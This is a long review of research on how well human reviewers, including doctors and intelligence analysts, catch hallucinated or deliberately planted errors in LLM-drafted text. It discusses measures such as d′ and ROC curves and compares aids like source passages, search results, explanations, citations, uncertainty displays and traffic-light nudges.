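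Researchers should also check the corrections. A reviewer may notice that the port notice does not mention June and then replace it with another wrong month. She may also "correct" a sound claim and make it false. Suppose the reviewer in the running example fails to fix a quarter of the errors she catches and turns a tenth of the sound claims she flags into errors. The finished report then contains about 1.3 errors, compared with 2 in the draft: 0.8 that she missed, 0.3 that she failed to fix and 0.24 that she introduced. Her hit rate is 60%, but her review has reduced the number of errors by only a third. The remaining errors affect the report's reader, so researchers should have the finished version labelled against the sources too.

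Each judgement, including each approval, needs a confidence rating so that researchers can see how often reviewers are right when they say they are very sure. Average confidence is much less informative. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, it was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group, including the one that missed most of the wrong answers.

Time matters because an organisation could always get more checking done by allowing more hours for it. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants took about 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with the three paragraphs and 25 with the LLM's explanation. These averages include only correct judgements, so they do not show how long people spent on the answers they misjudged.

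Software can also log whether the reviewer opened the source. Irons and colleagues excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds or for which they barely used the supporting material. This is reasonable when comparing aids, since an aid can't help someone who ignores it. A study of human oversight should keep such cases, because approving a claim without opening its source is one of the failures it is meant to detect.

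Some analysts will want to answer "cannot tell", which is often the right professional response but makes scores hard to compare. Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study in which professionals were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and undecided the rest of the time. Novices were right 80% of the time and wrong 12%. Which group did better depends on how undecided answers are scored. If researchers drop them, they reward people for avoiding hard cases. Robson and colleagues suggest asking two questions instead. For a report, the first would be whether the claim is more likely supported or unsupported, and the second whether there is enough evidence to decide.

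### Detection, reliance and trust

Many experiments on human review measure reliance (whether people follow the AI's output) or trust (what they believe about it) rather than measuring detection directly. For example, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tests whether a disclaimer, or highlighting the words where an LLM's uncertainty was highest, changes how people use its advice. In tasks that require a numerical estimate, participants can move part of the way towards the LLM's number, so reliance is a matter of degree.

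Reviewers can rely on an LLM the right amount without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Irons and colleagues treat acceptance of about 70% as appropriate in their experiment because about 70% of the answers were right. But a participant who rejected 30% of the answers at random would also meet this standard. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate would both be 30%, and her d′ would be 0. An analyst can also detect an error and leave it in, perhaps because she has run out of time or assumes the LLM had information she didn't.

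Self-reported trust tracks reliance to some extent. Across all participants in the same experiment, trust in the AI that produced the answers correlated with acceptance at 0.57, and so accounted for about a third of the variation in acceptance (0.57² ≈ 0.32). However, participants rated their trust after the task, and Irons and colleagues suggest that some may have reported high trust because they had just accepted most of the answers.

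Other self-reports would have misled anyone who used them to choose an aid. Participants trusted the LLM's explanation about as much as others trusted the article or the paragraphs, and trust in this supporting material had almost no correlation with acceptance (0.06). Those who saw the explanation rated it as more useful than others rated the full article (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5), though they caught far fewer errors. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped participants detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the LLM. One would expect this from people who had just found out that it was wrong, though the extra reading may also have annoyed them. An agency that chose its review software by user satisfaction could easily choose the version with which reviewers miss more errors.

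### Where d′ goes wrong

The formula for d′ assumes that reviewers' doubt varies as much among false claims as among sound ones. This is questionable for intelligence reports, because false claims range from absurd to nearly undetectable. Suppose doubt has a standard deviation of 1 for sound claims and 1.5 for false ones, and averages 2 points higher for false claims. If a warning raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.5% only by lowering reviewers' threshold for rejecting claims, the calculated d′ would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. Researchers would wrongly conclude that the warning had made reviewers slightly worse at telling false claims from sound ones.

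With confidence ratings, researchers can measure discrimination without the equal-variance assumption. They calculate H and F at each level of confidence and plot the pairs as a curve, called the receiver operating characteristic. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

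A more immediate problem is that Z(0%) and Z(100%) are infinite. With two false claims per report, a reviewer's hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone whose long-run hit rate is 60% will catch neither or both about half the time. The usual correction replaces 0% with 0.5/n and 100% with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of false claims for the hit rate and the number of sound claims for the false-alarm rate. This works tolerably with 25 items, as in Wixted's example, where a perfect score becomes 98%.

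With only two false claims, the correction gives misleading results. A reviewer who approves everything has an H of 0, which becomes 0.5/2 = 25%, and an F of 0, which becomes 0.5/48 ≈ 1%. Her d′ is about 1.6, nearly as high as that of the reviewer who catches 60% of the errors. Wixted advises changing the procedure when many participants have extreme rates, for example by giving them more items. Researchers can also pool several reviewers' answers before calculating d′, but the result doesn't show how individuals performed. In either case, they should publish the raw counts so readers can see how much of the result comes from the correction.

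Finally, calculating F requires a count of sound claims, and an ordinary report is not divided into claims. If the researchers count 48 sound claims, 2.4 false alarms give an F of 5%. If they divide the same text into 24 longer claims, F becomes 10% and d′ drops from 1.9 to 1.5, even though the review is the same. Some objections, such as "the whole draft is too confident", do not apply to any single claim. When reviewers edit freely, it is safer to report the errors caught, the errors missed and the number of wrong objections per report, and to leave out d′.

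Researchers who want a single measure of ability can show reviewers two versions of a passage and ask which one the sources support. Because reviewers must choose one, their general readiness to flag errors doesn't affect the score, and Wixted considers percentage correct a fine measure for this kind of test. But the test differs from an analyst's actual work, where she sees only one draft and isn't told that it contains an error.

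## Hallucinated claims: what readers notice and which aids help

People are fairly good at spotting a false sentence when they see it alone and are asked whether it is true. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, tested this on 27 volunteers aged 19 to 30, most of them students, while recording their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, then read a sentence describing it, shown one word at a time, and answered whether the sentence matched the photograph. The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that describes images. The researchers took one sentence that clearly contained a hallucination and one that did not from each of 60 descriptions, so each person judged 120 sentences, half of them false.

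Participants judged 101.14 sentences correctly on average, or 84.29%. If the published spread of ±6.53 sentences is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 86%. Participants recognised 90.88% of errors about how things in the picture relate to each other, 89.30% of errors about which things are in it, and 86.18% of errors about attributes, such as how many there are. These differences were not statistically significant, and only 13 sentences contained a relation error, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the three types.

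The overall score is lower than the score for any type of error, so participants did worse on the sound sentences. Weighting the three error types by their number of sentences gives a hit rate of about 88%. This implies an accuracy of about 80% on sound sentences, or a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In a report of 25 claims with one error, a reviewer with these rates would usually catch the error but also flag about five sound claims.

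### Why ordinary reading is harder

An analyst reading a report will probably catch fewer than 88% of its hallucinated claims, because the experiment was easier than real work in several ways. Participants had to judge every sentence, could not skim because the words appeared one by one, and had seen all the evidence a few seconds earlier. The researchers also picked sentences that were clearly wrong. An analyst has to decide which of 25 claims to doubt, then find the right document and the right line in it. The experiment was harder in one way, since participants could not look at the photograph again, while an analyst can reopen a source.

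*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on LLM output without checking its accuracy.

The brain recordings suggest that errors readers miss mostly produce no reaction in the brain. False words that participants caught produced stronger responses than correct words, but those they missed produced no reliable difference. The stronger responses began about a tenth of a second after the word appeared. Software trained on the recordings could tell caught errors from correct words but did little better than chance on missed ones, so a headset would not have warned readers about the errors they missed. However, participants missed an average of only about seven false sentences each, so a small difference could easily have gone undetected.

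### What people say gives an error away

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% said they relied on intuition or common sense.

These answers cover only the hallucinations that people noticed. They leave out well-written false claims that nobody caught, so they will make poor quality look like a more reliable sign of hallucination than it is. Another 14% of users were not sure whether they had ever met a hallucination. One of them had not noticed any but could not rule out having been affected.

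Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, watched people look for errors instead of relying on their memory. Twelve young adults who used LLMs daily read biographies, accounts of events and scientific explanations written by Qwen3-8B, another small model, and highlighted whatever seemed doubtful. Both very specific details and vague passages made them suspicious. On unfamiliar subjects, they often distrusted the whole text but couldn't pick out a particular claim.

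These signs would not help an analyst much. Intelligence reports exist largely to provide names, dates and quantities, so a reader who distrusts specific details will raise many false alarms. The sentence about the June closure in the Velm draft is well formed, has a citation, and is neither oddly precise nor vague.

### Search results

*Catch Me if You Search* measured how far outside evidence helps. Its 560 participants, US adults recruited online, each rated the accuracy of nine answers to general questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were genuine, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote them in August 2024, following instructions to produce each kind. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot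 of the results. The average ratings were:

| Type of answer | No search results | Supplied results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results lowered ratings of minor hallucinations by 0.13 to 0.45 points and of major ones by 0.17 to 0.55 (rough 95% intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). When participants did their own searches, ratings fell by 0.08 to 0.40 and 0.17 to 0.59 points, respectively. Neither kind of search lowered ratings of genuine answers, so participants were not just more suspicious of every answer. The gap between ratings of genuine answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when participants did their own searches.

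Even so, participants in both search groups still rated minor hallucinations above the midpoint of the scale. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, so most people had the information they needed to reject the claim, but many apparently did not use it. Participants did not give yes-or-no verdicts, so the experiment does not provide a hit rate.

Searching for themselves also made people more willing to believe genuine answers and more confident in judging them, while supplied results did not raise belief in genuine answers. *Catch Me if You Search* suggests that people are wary when an AI system supplies evidence confirming its own answer. Both search groups rated the LLM slightly lower afterwards, at 3.34 and 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without results.

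An analyst would probably gain less from searching than these participants did. The third group was required to search for every answer, while an analyst would have to decide to search. The participants' questions also had well-documented answers. A search for the port of Velm might return nothing about June, which would neither confirm nor refute the claim, or only copies of the dock worker's post. The paper also cites earlier work in which searching online made people more likely to believe misinformation.

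### Source passages and explanations

When a claim is supposed to come from a particular document, showing readers that document is the more direct aid. Irons and colleagues showed two of their three groups of 54 people either the full article or three paragraphs retrieved from it, and showed the third an LLM's explanation instead. By a rough estimate, the first two groups caught nearly twice as many of the wrong answers as the third.

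GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, had answered all 15 questions about the three articles correctly, so the researchers seeded errors by telling it to produce plausible but incorrect answers as well. One incorrect answer gave Alberta, Canada, as the location of a study carried out in Scotland.

Overall accuracy was only 2.6 points lower with the retrieved paragraphs than with the full article. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about 2 points in favour of the paragraphs to 7 points in favour of the article, so a modest loss of accuracy is still possible. Each answer took about 13 seconds less with the paragraphs, with an interval from 5 to 21 seconds. At these speeds, checking a report with 25 claims would take about 14 minutes with paragraphs and 19 with full articles. The articles were short pieces for a general audience,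 so with long technical documents both times would probably be longer and the difference between them larger.

Readers of the explanation accepted answers at a rate 15 percentage points higher than readers of the full article (95% interval 11 to 19). They did significantly worse than both other groups on the wrong answers.

Irons and colleagues used the same model to write the answers and the explanations, and instructed it to justify each answer. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In a few cases the model's explanation instead identified the answer as wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The experiment therefore tested explanations that usually supported the error but that readers believed came from an impartial check. An LLM instructed to look for contradictions might do less harm. Irons and colleagues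 suggest having an LLM give arguments both for and against an answer, which has reduced over-reliance in some other studies without eliminating it.

Irons and colleagues also split the results by type of answer. For simple answers, such as the location of a study, accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating. The result is plausible, though, because three paragraphs cannot contain everything that a summary draws on. Similarly, the claim that Velm is "very likely" moving to military use rests on three sources, and no single passage from them could settle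 it.

### Why independent evidence helps more

Suppose the LLM invented the June closure because it misread the port notice. If the analyst asks for an explanation, the LLM may well repeat the misreading and add a reason, such as dredging in two stages. But an analyst who reads the notice itself will find only the dates in May.

An invented calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 4% of claims are false, and an LLM's explanation defends 95% of the sound claims and 90% of the false ones. Among the claims it defends, the share that are false is:

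(0.04 × 0.90) ÷ (0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 3.8%

The analyst has learned almost nothing, because she started at 4%. Now suppose a source passage appears to support 95% of the sound claims but only 10% of the false ones:

(0.04 × 0.10) ÷ (0.04 × 0.10 + 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%

Her remaining doubt is about a tenth of what it was. It is a mistake to feel equally reassured in both cases, but participants in Irons and colleagues' study seem to have done so, since they trusted the explanation about as much as the article.

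Irons and colleagues favour a different account, based on earlier research on automation. People in that research tended to do well when a machine gathered information for them and badly when it also recommended a decision, because they stopped thinking about the task. The two accounts lead to different predictions about a second, unrelated LLM that checks the draft and gives a verdict. If independence is what counts, this checker should help when its errors differ from the first model's. If recommendations are the problem, readers may still stop checking for themselves. The experiment cannot show which account is right, because its explanation was not independent and also included a recommendation.

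An aid can also be only partly independent of the LLM. The software of Irons and colleagues chose paragraphs by matching their words to the LLM's answer, so although the text was independent of the LLM, its selection depended on what the LLM had written. This kind of selection may have mattered in an experiment described in *HoT* (2025), in which 63 students checked LLM answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Some saw highlights linking the LLM's reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, but they also made people more inclined to believe that an answer was right. An LLM can draw the wrong conclusion from the highlighted facts even when those facts are real.

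Changing how an LLM presents its reasoning seems to make less difference than adding new evidence. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared a plain written explanation with three interactive formats across nine types of error and found no significant difference in accuracy for any type. The interactive formats usually scored slightly higher, but these non-significant differences only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the formats' benefits extend across different types of error.

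Although explanations can be harmful, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. An analyst who does ask an LLM to explain a claim should therefore check the explanation for contradictions, but a consistent explanation is little evidence that the claim is true.

### Citations

A citation only points to where the evidence should be, so it doesn't help readers who don't follow it, though it may still reassure them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken, invalid or hallucinated references raised trust as much as valid ones did.

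The study measured trust and willingness to share, so it does not show how many errors the references led people to miss. Its large, high-quality sample still makes it good evidence that readers react to the presence of references without checking them. Analysts are trained to care about sources and may behave differently, but none of these experiments tested that.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people compare answers from retrieval-augmented systems before and after seeing various explanations. Naming the source increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored it on subjective ones. If analysts behave the same way, citations would reassure them most on factual claims where a hallucinated detail is likely, such as the June closure.

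Review software could reduce this risk by showing the cited passage next to the claim, so that the reader does not have to open the document. Irons and colleagues got encouraging results with retrieved paragraphs, but those paragraphs came from the real article rather than from a source cited by an LLM.

### Displays of uncertainty

Some systems mark the parts of a text that the LLM is unsure about. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three versions on 192 US adults with university degrees and no medical job. Each participant answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open links and search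 the web.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with scores for each step and 61.7% with a single score. The differences were not significant. In every group, participants accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

The displays did change behaviour. People who saw shaded words agreed with the LLM 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% in the group without a display. People who saw scores for each step checked less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions (95% interval 21.3% to 42.2%), compared with 55.7% (45.0% to 66.4%) in the group without a display, and they ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside help. Since their accuracy did not improve, it may only have made them feel that they had checked.

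The researchers calculated the shading scores from the probability the LLM had given to each word, and got the other scores by prompting the LLM to rate its own confidence. LLMs often give high confidence ratings to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not select questions on which the scores were good, so better scores might give better results. An unmarked sentence in such a system can still be wrong, since it is unmarked only because the LLM's confidence score for it was not low.

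In other experiments, uncertainty displays made people more cautious but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust even when it marked text the AI was confident about. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

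### Checking one claim at a time

A long report contains more claims than most analysts have time to check, so software that shows them where to start could be useful even if it cannot determine which claims are true. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, which lists the most doubtful claims in order of priority, describes how each might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same method to estimate support.

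Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed two LLM texts, one with each display, as if preparing them for a teammate. They had to make exactly five checks per text and could open a Wikipedia page or ask an LLM for each check. On average, they used 0.13 of the five checks on error-free text with U-Lens and 1.75 with the labels. They also finished sooner with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

Participants sometimes checked the right item but misjudged it. They judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that was not significant in such a small group. Nearly all the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so in more than a quarter of cases they examined an error, with a source available, and still misjudged it.

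Whole-number counts from 18 participants cannot average 0.13 or 1.75, but counts from 16 can, so some of the results probably leave out two people. The study also fixed the number of checks, so it did not measure what share of all the errors in a text people would find.

It does indicate how long checking everything would take. Each check, from choosing a method to recording a verdict, took about 2.7 minutes with U-Lens and 3.5 with the labels. At that rate, a report with 25 claims would take more than an hour to check with U-Lens and nearly an hour and a half with the labels. This is several times longer than the estimate from Irons and colleagues, whose participants had the relevant article or paragraphs in front of them and only had to tick or cross an answer.

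Guided checking can also make people too sure of the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a checklist for reviewing an AI agent's work, with links from each requirement to the step where the agent dealt with it. People found errors faster but had more false confidence. Six participants in the U-Lens study worried that the list of doubtful claims broke up their reading or could make them overlook other text. One admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and so could have missed errors that the software failed to mark.

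## Professionals given wrong AI advice: trials in medicine and other fields

Most participants in the experiments on hallucinated claims were students or online volunteers with little professional knowledge to check the LLM's claims against. Analysts have such knowledge, which might help them catch false claims. The best evidence on whether it does comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned qualified doctors to receive sound or faulty AI advice. Palmieri and colleagues found no full evaluation of human oversight in intelligence work.

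Hospitals, like intelligence agencies, rely on people to review AI text. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that people do not always do this effectively and consistently.

### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 22 of them were offered GPT-4o's advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other 22 were offered it without those errors. Everyone could also use ordinary reference material. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70%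 of the participants in both groups read it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them, according to the trial's registration record, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the diagnoses a participant considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

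Doctors offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the single most likely diagnosis, they scored 76.1%, compared with 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

The unadjusted difference between 84.9% and 73.3% is 11.6 points, smaller than the adjusted figure of 14.0. With 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily have stronger doctors by chance, and adjustment estimates the difference between similar doctors. The adjusted figure would be larger if the group with the flawed advice happened to have the stronger doctors. They would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others on equal advice, which would have hidden part of the harm. Unfinished cases can have a similar effect if one group leaves out more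 of the hard ones. The adjusted figure depends on which characteristics the researchers adjust for, but the choice matters little here because 11.6 is well inside the interval around 14.0.

Both figures understate the effect of one piece of flawed advice, because they average over three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by 28 points on each of the other cases. If the 30% of doctors who never consulted the advice also lost nothing, those who did consult it lost about 40 points per flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7). These estimates are rough, partly because a doctor who spots one error may grow wary of sound advice in the next case and do worse there.

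### What the score leaves out

The trial measured the quality of diagnoses, so it does not show how often doctors caught wrong advice (the hit rate) or rejected sound advice (the false-alarm rate). A doctor could notice that the advice was wrong and still miss the right diagnosis, or reach the right diagnosis without reading the advice. A doctor who rejected sound advice would lose points only if her own answer was worse.

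The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers weighted the answers. The plan they registered in April 2025, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gave 2 points for the best answer on the most likely diagnosis. MedPath's later record gives 18 points for that answer and no more than 1 for any other. If a participant lists three diagnoses with one finding for and one against each, the top diagnosis accounts for 9% of the points under the first scheme (2 of 23) and 60% under the second (18 of 30). The heavier weight is defensible, since doctors treat patients for the diagnosis they settle on, but it makes the overall score much more sensitive to the answer that the planted errors were most likely to change. The separate result for the top diagnosis avoids this problem, because both schemes give half marks for a reasonable answer and full marks for the best one.

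All of these results are based on three planted errors. The confidence intervals show how much they might vary with other doctors, but not with other errors, which might have been much easier or harder to catch.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the harm, since every participant had taken it. The training may still have reduced the harm, but testing that would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

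Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it. In an earlier trial by Qazi's team, 58 doctors scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, according to LUMS, the university where he works. Comparing that 43% with the 73.3% from the later trial would show that even flawed AI advice is better than none only if both trials used the same cases and marking. The benefit of sound advice is also uncertain. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4 and found no significant improvement.

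*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This figure presumably refers to the odds, since the probability of being right can't rise tenfold if it is already above 10%.

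### Wrong information or automation bias

The Lahore team attributes the lower scores to automation bias. The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation. Doctors given a misleading textbook page or a mistaken referral letter would presumably do worse too. Everyone in the trial knew the advice came from ChatGPT, so the results cannot separate the two explanations.

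To separate them, researchers would need two further groups who read the same advice, sound or flawed, but believe that a human colleague wrote it. These invented scores show two possible outcomes:

| Supposed author | Sound advice | Flawed advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
| Colleague, outcome A | 85% | 71% | 14 points |
| Colleague, outcome B | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

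Outcome A would support the objection, because the same errors would do the same damage whether doctors thought an LLM or a colleague wrote the advice. In outcome B, 10 of the 14 points lost would come from the belief that an LLM wrote it. Doctors might even lose more points when they think the advice is a colleague's, if they trust colleagues more than machines.

If each of the four groups had 22 doctors and results varied as much as in the Lahore trial, the 95% interval for the difference between the two losses would extend about 8 points either way. An experiment with 88 doctors could therefore detect a difference as large as the one in outcome B but could easily miss one of 4 or 5 points.

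LLMs' fluent, confident style may mislead readers even when they think a person wrote the text. A trial that changes only the author's name would also miss this effect. Testing for it would require another group that reads the same mistake in a real colleague's own words.

The same gap affects an older experiment with radiologists, by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the findings were. For each one they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists' own ratings were correct this often:

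| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The experiment used no real AI product, so it measures how people respond to advice they think is automated. It doesn't show whether they would have followed a senior colleague just as readily.

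The dispute matters little to an agency that only wants to know how many errors get past its reviewers. It matters more to one choosing a remedy. If people defer to any competent-looking text, a course on the weaknesses of LLMs addresses the wrong problem, and drafts by junior analysts also need closer checking. The dispute also matters to an agency deciding whether LLMs should take over drafting from people. If automation bias is real, more errors would reach the final report even if the LLM made no more mistakes than the people it replaced.

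### A traffic light from three models

The Lahore team next tested a remedy, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice to both groups contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw a two-part "nudge", a change to what people see that leaves them free to decide.

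The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second rated the advice on each case with a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the advice, and the average determined the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

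The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly as large as the loss in the first trial. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. The trials don't show how much of the damage found in 2025 the nudge undid, because the second trial used a different model and had no group with error-free advice.

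A nudge that only made doctors suspicious of all advice might have lowered their scores on the three cases with sound advice. A gain across all six cases is therefore better evidence that the nudge helped doctors tell sound advice from flawed advice than a gain on the flawed cases alone would be. The evidence is still weak, because a doctor who needlessly rejects sound advice may still reach the right diagnosis.

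The "nudge" gave doctors new information as well as a reminder to be careful, because a red light marked the advice they should doubt. This may explain why it worked when the uncertainty displays tested by Villavicencio and colleagues did not. Those displays relied on the confidence of the same LLM that had written the answers, while two of the three models behind the traffic light came from other companies. The result fits the view that a check helps when it is independent of the draft. But participants saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

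Planted errors probably make such a light look better than it is, because the three models were judging mistakes that none of them had made. GPT-5.1 may be confident in a mistake of its own, and the other two models may share the misunderstanding. The light would then stay orange or turn green on the errors that the doctor most needs to catch.

### Expertise and the order of work

In a study by Irons and colleagues, explanations from an LLM did not help members of the public, who missed most of the wrong answers after reading an explanation. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians were better able to identify and correct an LLM's errors when it explained its reasoning for a diagnosis.

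Professional knowledge is a likely reason for the difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research with doctors and lay people, suggests that physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people are more likely to adopt the explanation as their own. A radiologist who reads that a shadow indicates pneumonia can compare the shadow with what she knows pneumonia looks like. But the experiments also differed in their material and in the instructions given to the LLM, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

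Analysts fall somewhere between these groups. An analyst who has followed Velm for ten years knows how long dredging takes, so she can judge whether an explanation for a second closure makes sense. But to find out whether the port authority has announced the closure, she has to open the notice, just as a member of the public would.

Doctors lost some of this protection when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. Columbia DBMI reports that they became noticeably more likely to defer to it, particularly when an LLM's explanation came first. This is a problem for intelligence work, where analysts see the AI's draft first by design. An analyst could read the main sources and write down a provisional judgement before opening the draft, but this would take some of the time the draft was meant to save.

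### Reviewing drafts and seeing patients

Reviewing a draft is a somewhat different task from diagnosing a case with optional advice, and a study described by Medical Economics comes closer to it. Twenty physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and a few of the drafts contained errors. Nineteen physicians found the drafts helpful and 75% believed they were safe to use, yet experienced physicians missed obvious warning signs. The researchers suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but physicians in a hurry would have shown the same pattern.

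Results from real clinics are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes that doctors wrote after consultations with and without help from the chatbot, PreA. Software could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the LLM's content.

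This result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence that doctors catch errors. If the chatbot were wrong about 4% of patients and the doctors accepted every mistake, the other 96% of the notes would be unaffected, so the two sets would still look almost identical. To test whether doctors catch errors, the researchers would have to identify the chatbot's wrong statements and look for them in the notes.

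### From diagnosis to intelligence work

Trained people who were free to ignore AI advice still did worse when it was wrong, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to intelligence analysts. The 14-point figure is unlikely to carry over, because it depends on the six cases used and how they were marked.

Cases in medical trials have a right answer that experts agreed on in advance. Parts of an intelligence report do too, such as whether the port notice mentions a June closure, and on those parts a test of analysts can be marked as strictly as a test of doctors. But experts writing the answer key may disagree about whether Velm is moving to military use. The errors planted in the medical trials were flaws of diagnostic reasoning, so they are closer to errors in this kind of overall judgement, which are the hardest to score, than to an invented date.

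The doctors also had evidence that was easier to check. Each case gave them the patient's history, examination findings and first test results in one short text, and nobody had falsified any of it. An analyst's sources may run to hundreds of pages, and an opponent may have written some of them. Her one advantage is that a single document can sometimes settle a claim outright, but she has to find it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an algorithm as its output became harder to verify.

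Time limits also affect the comparison. The doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. Participants in the study by Mei and colleagues needed about three minutes to check one claim, so an analyst with twelve and a half minutes could check about four of the 25 claims in a report. Analysts may have more or less time than this, depending on the task, so a test should use their normal deadline.

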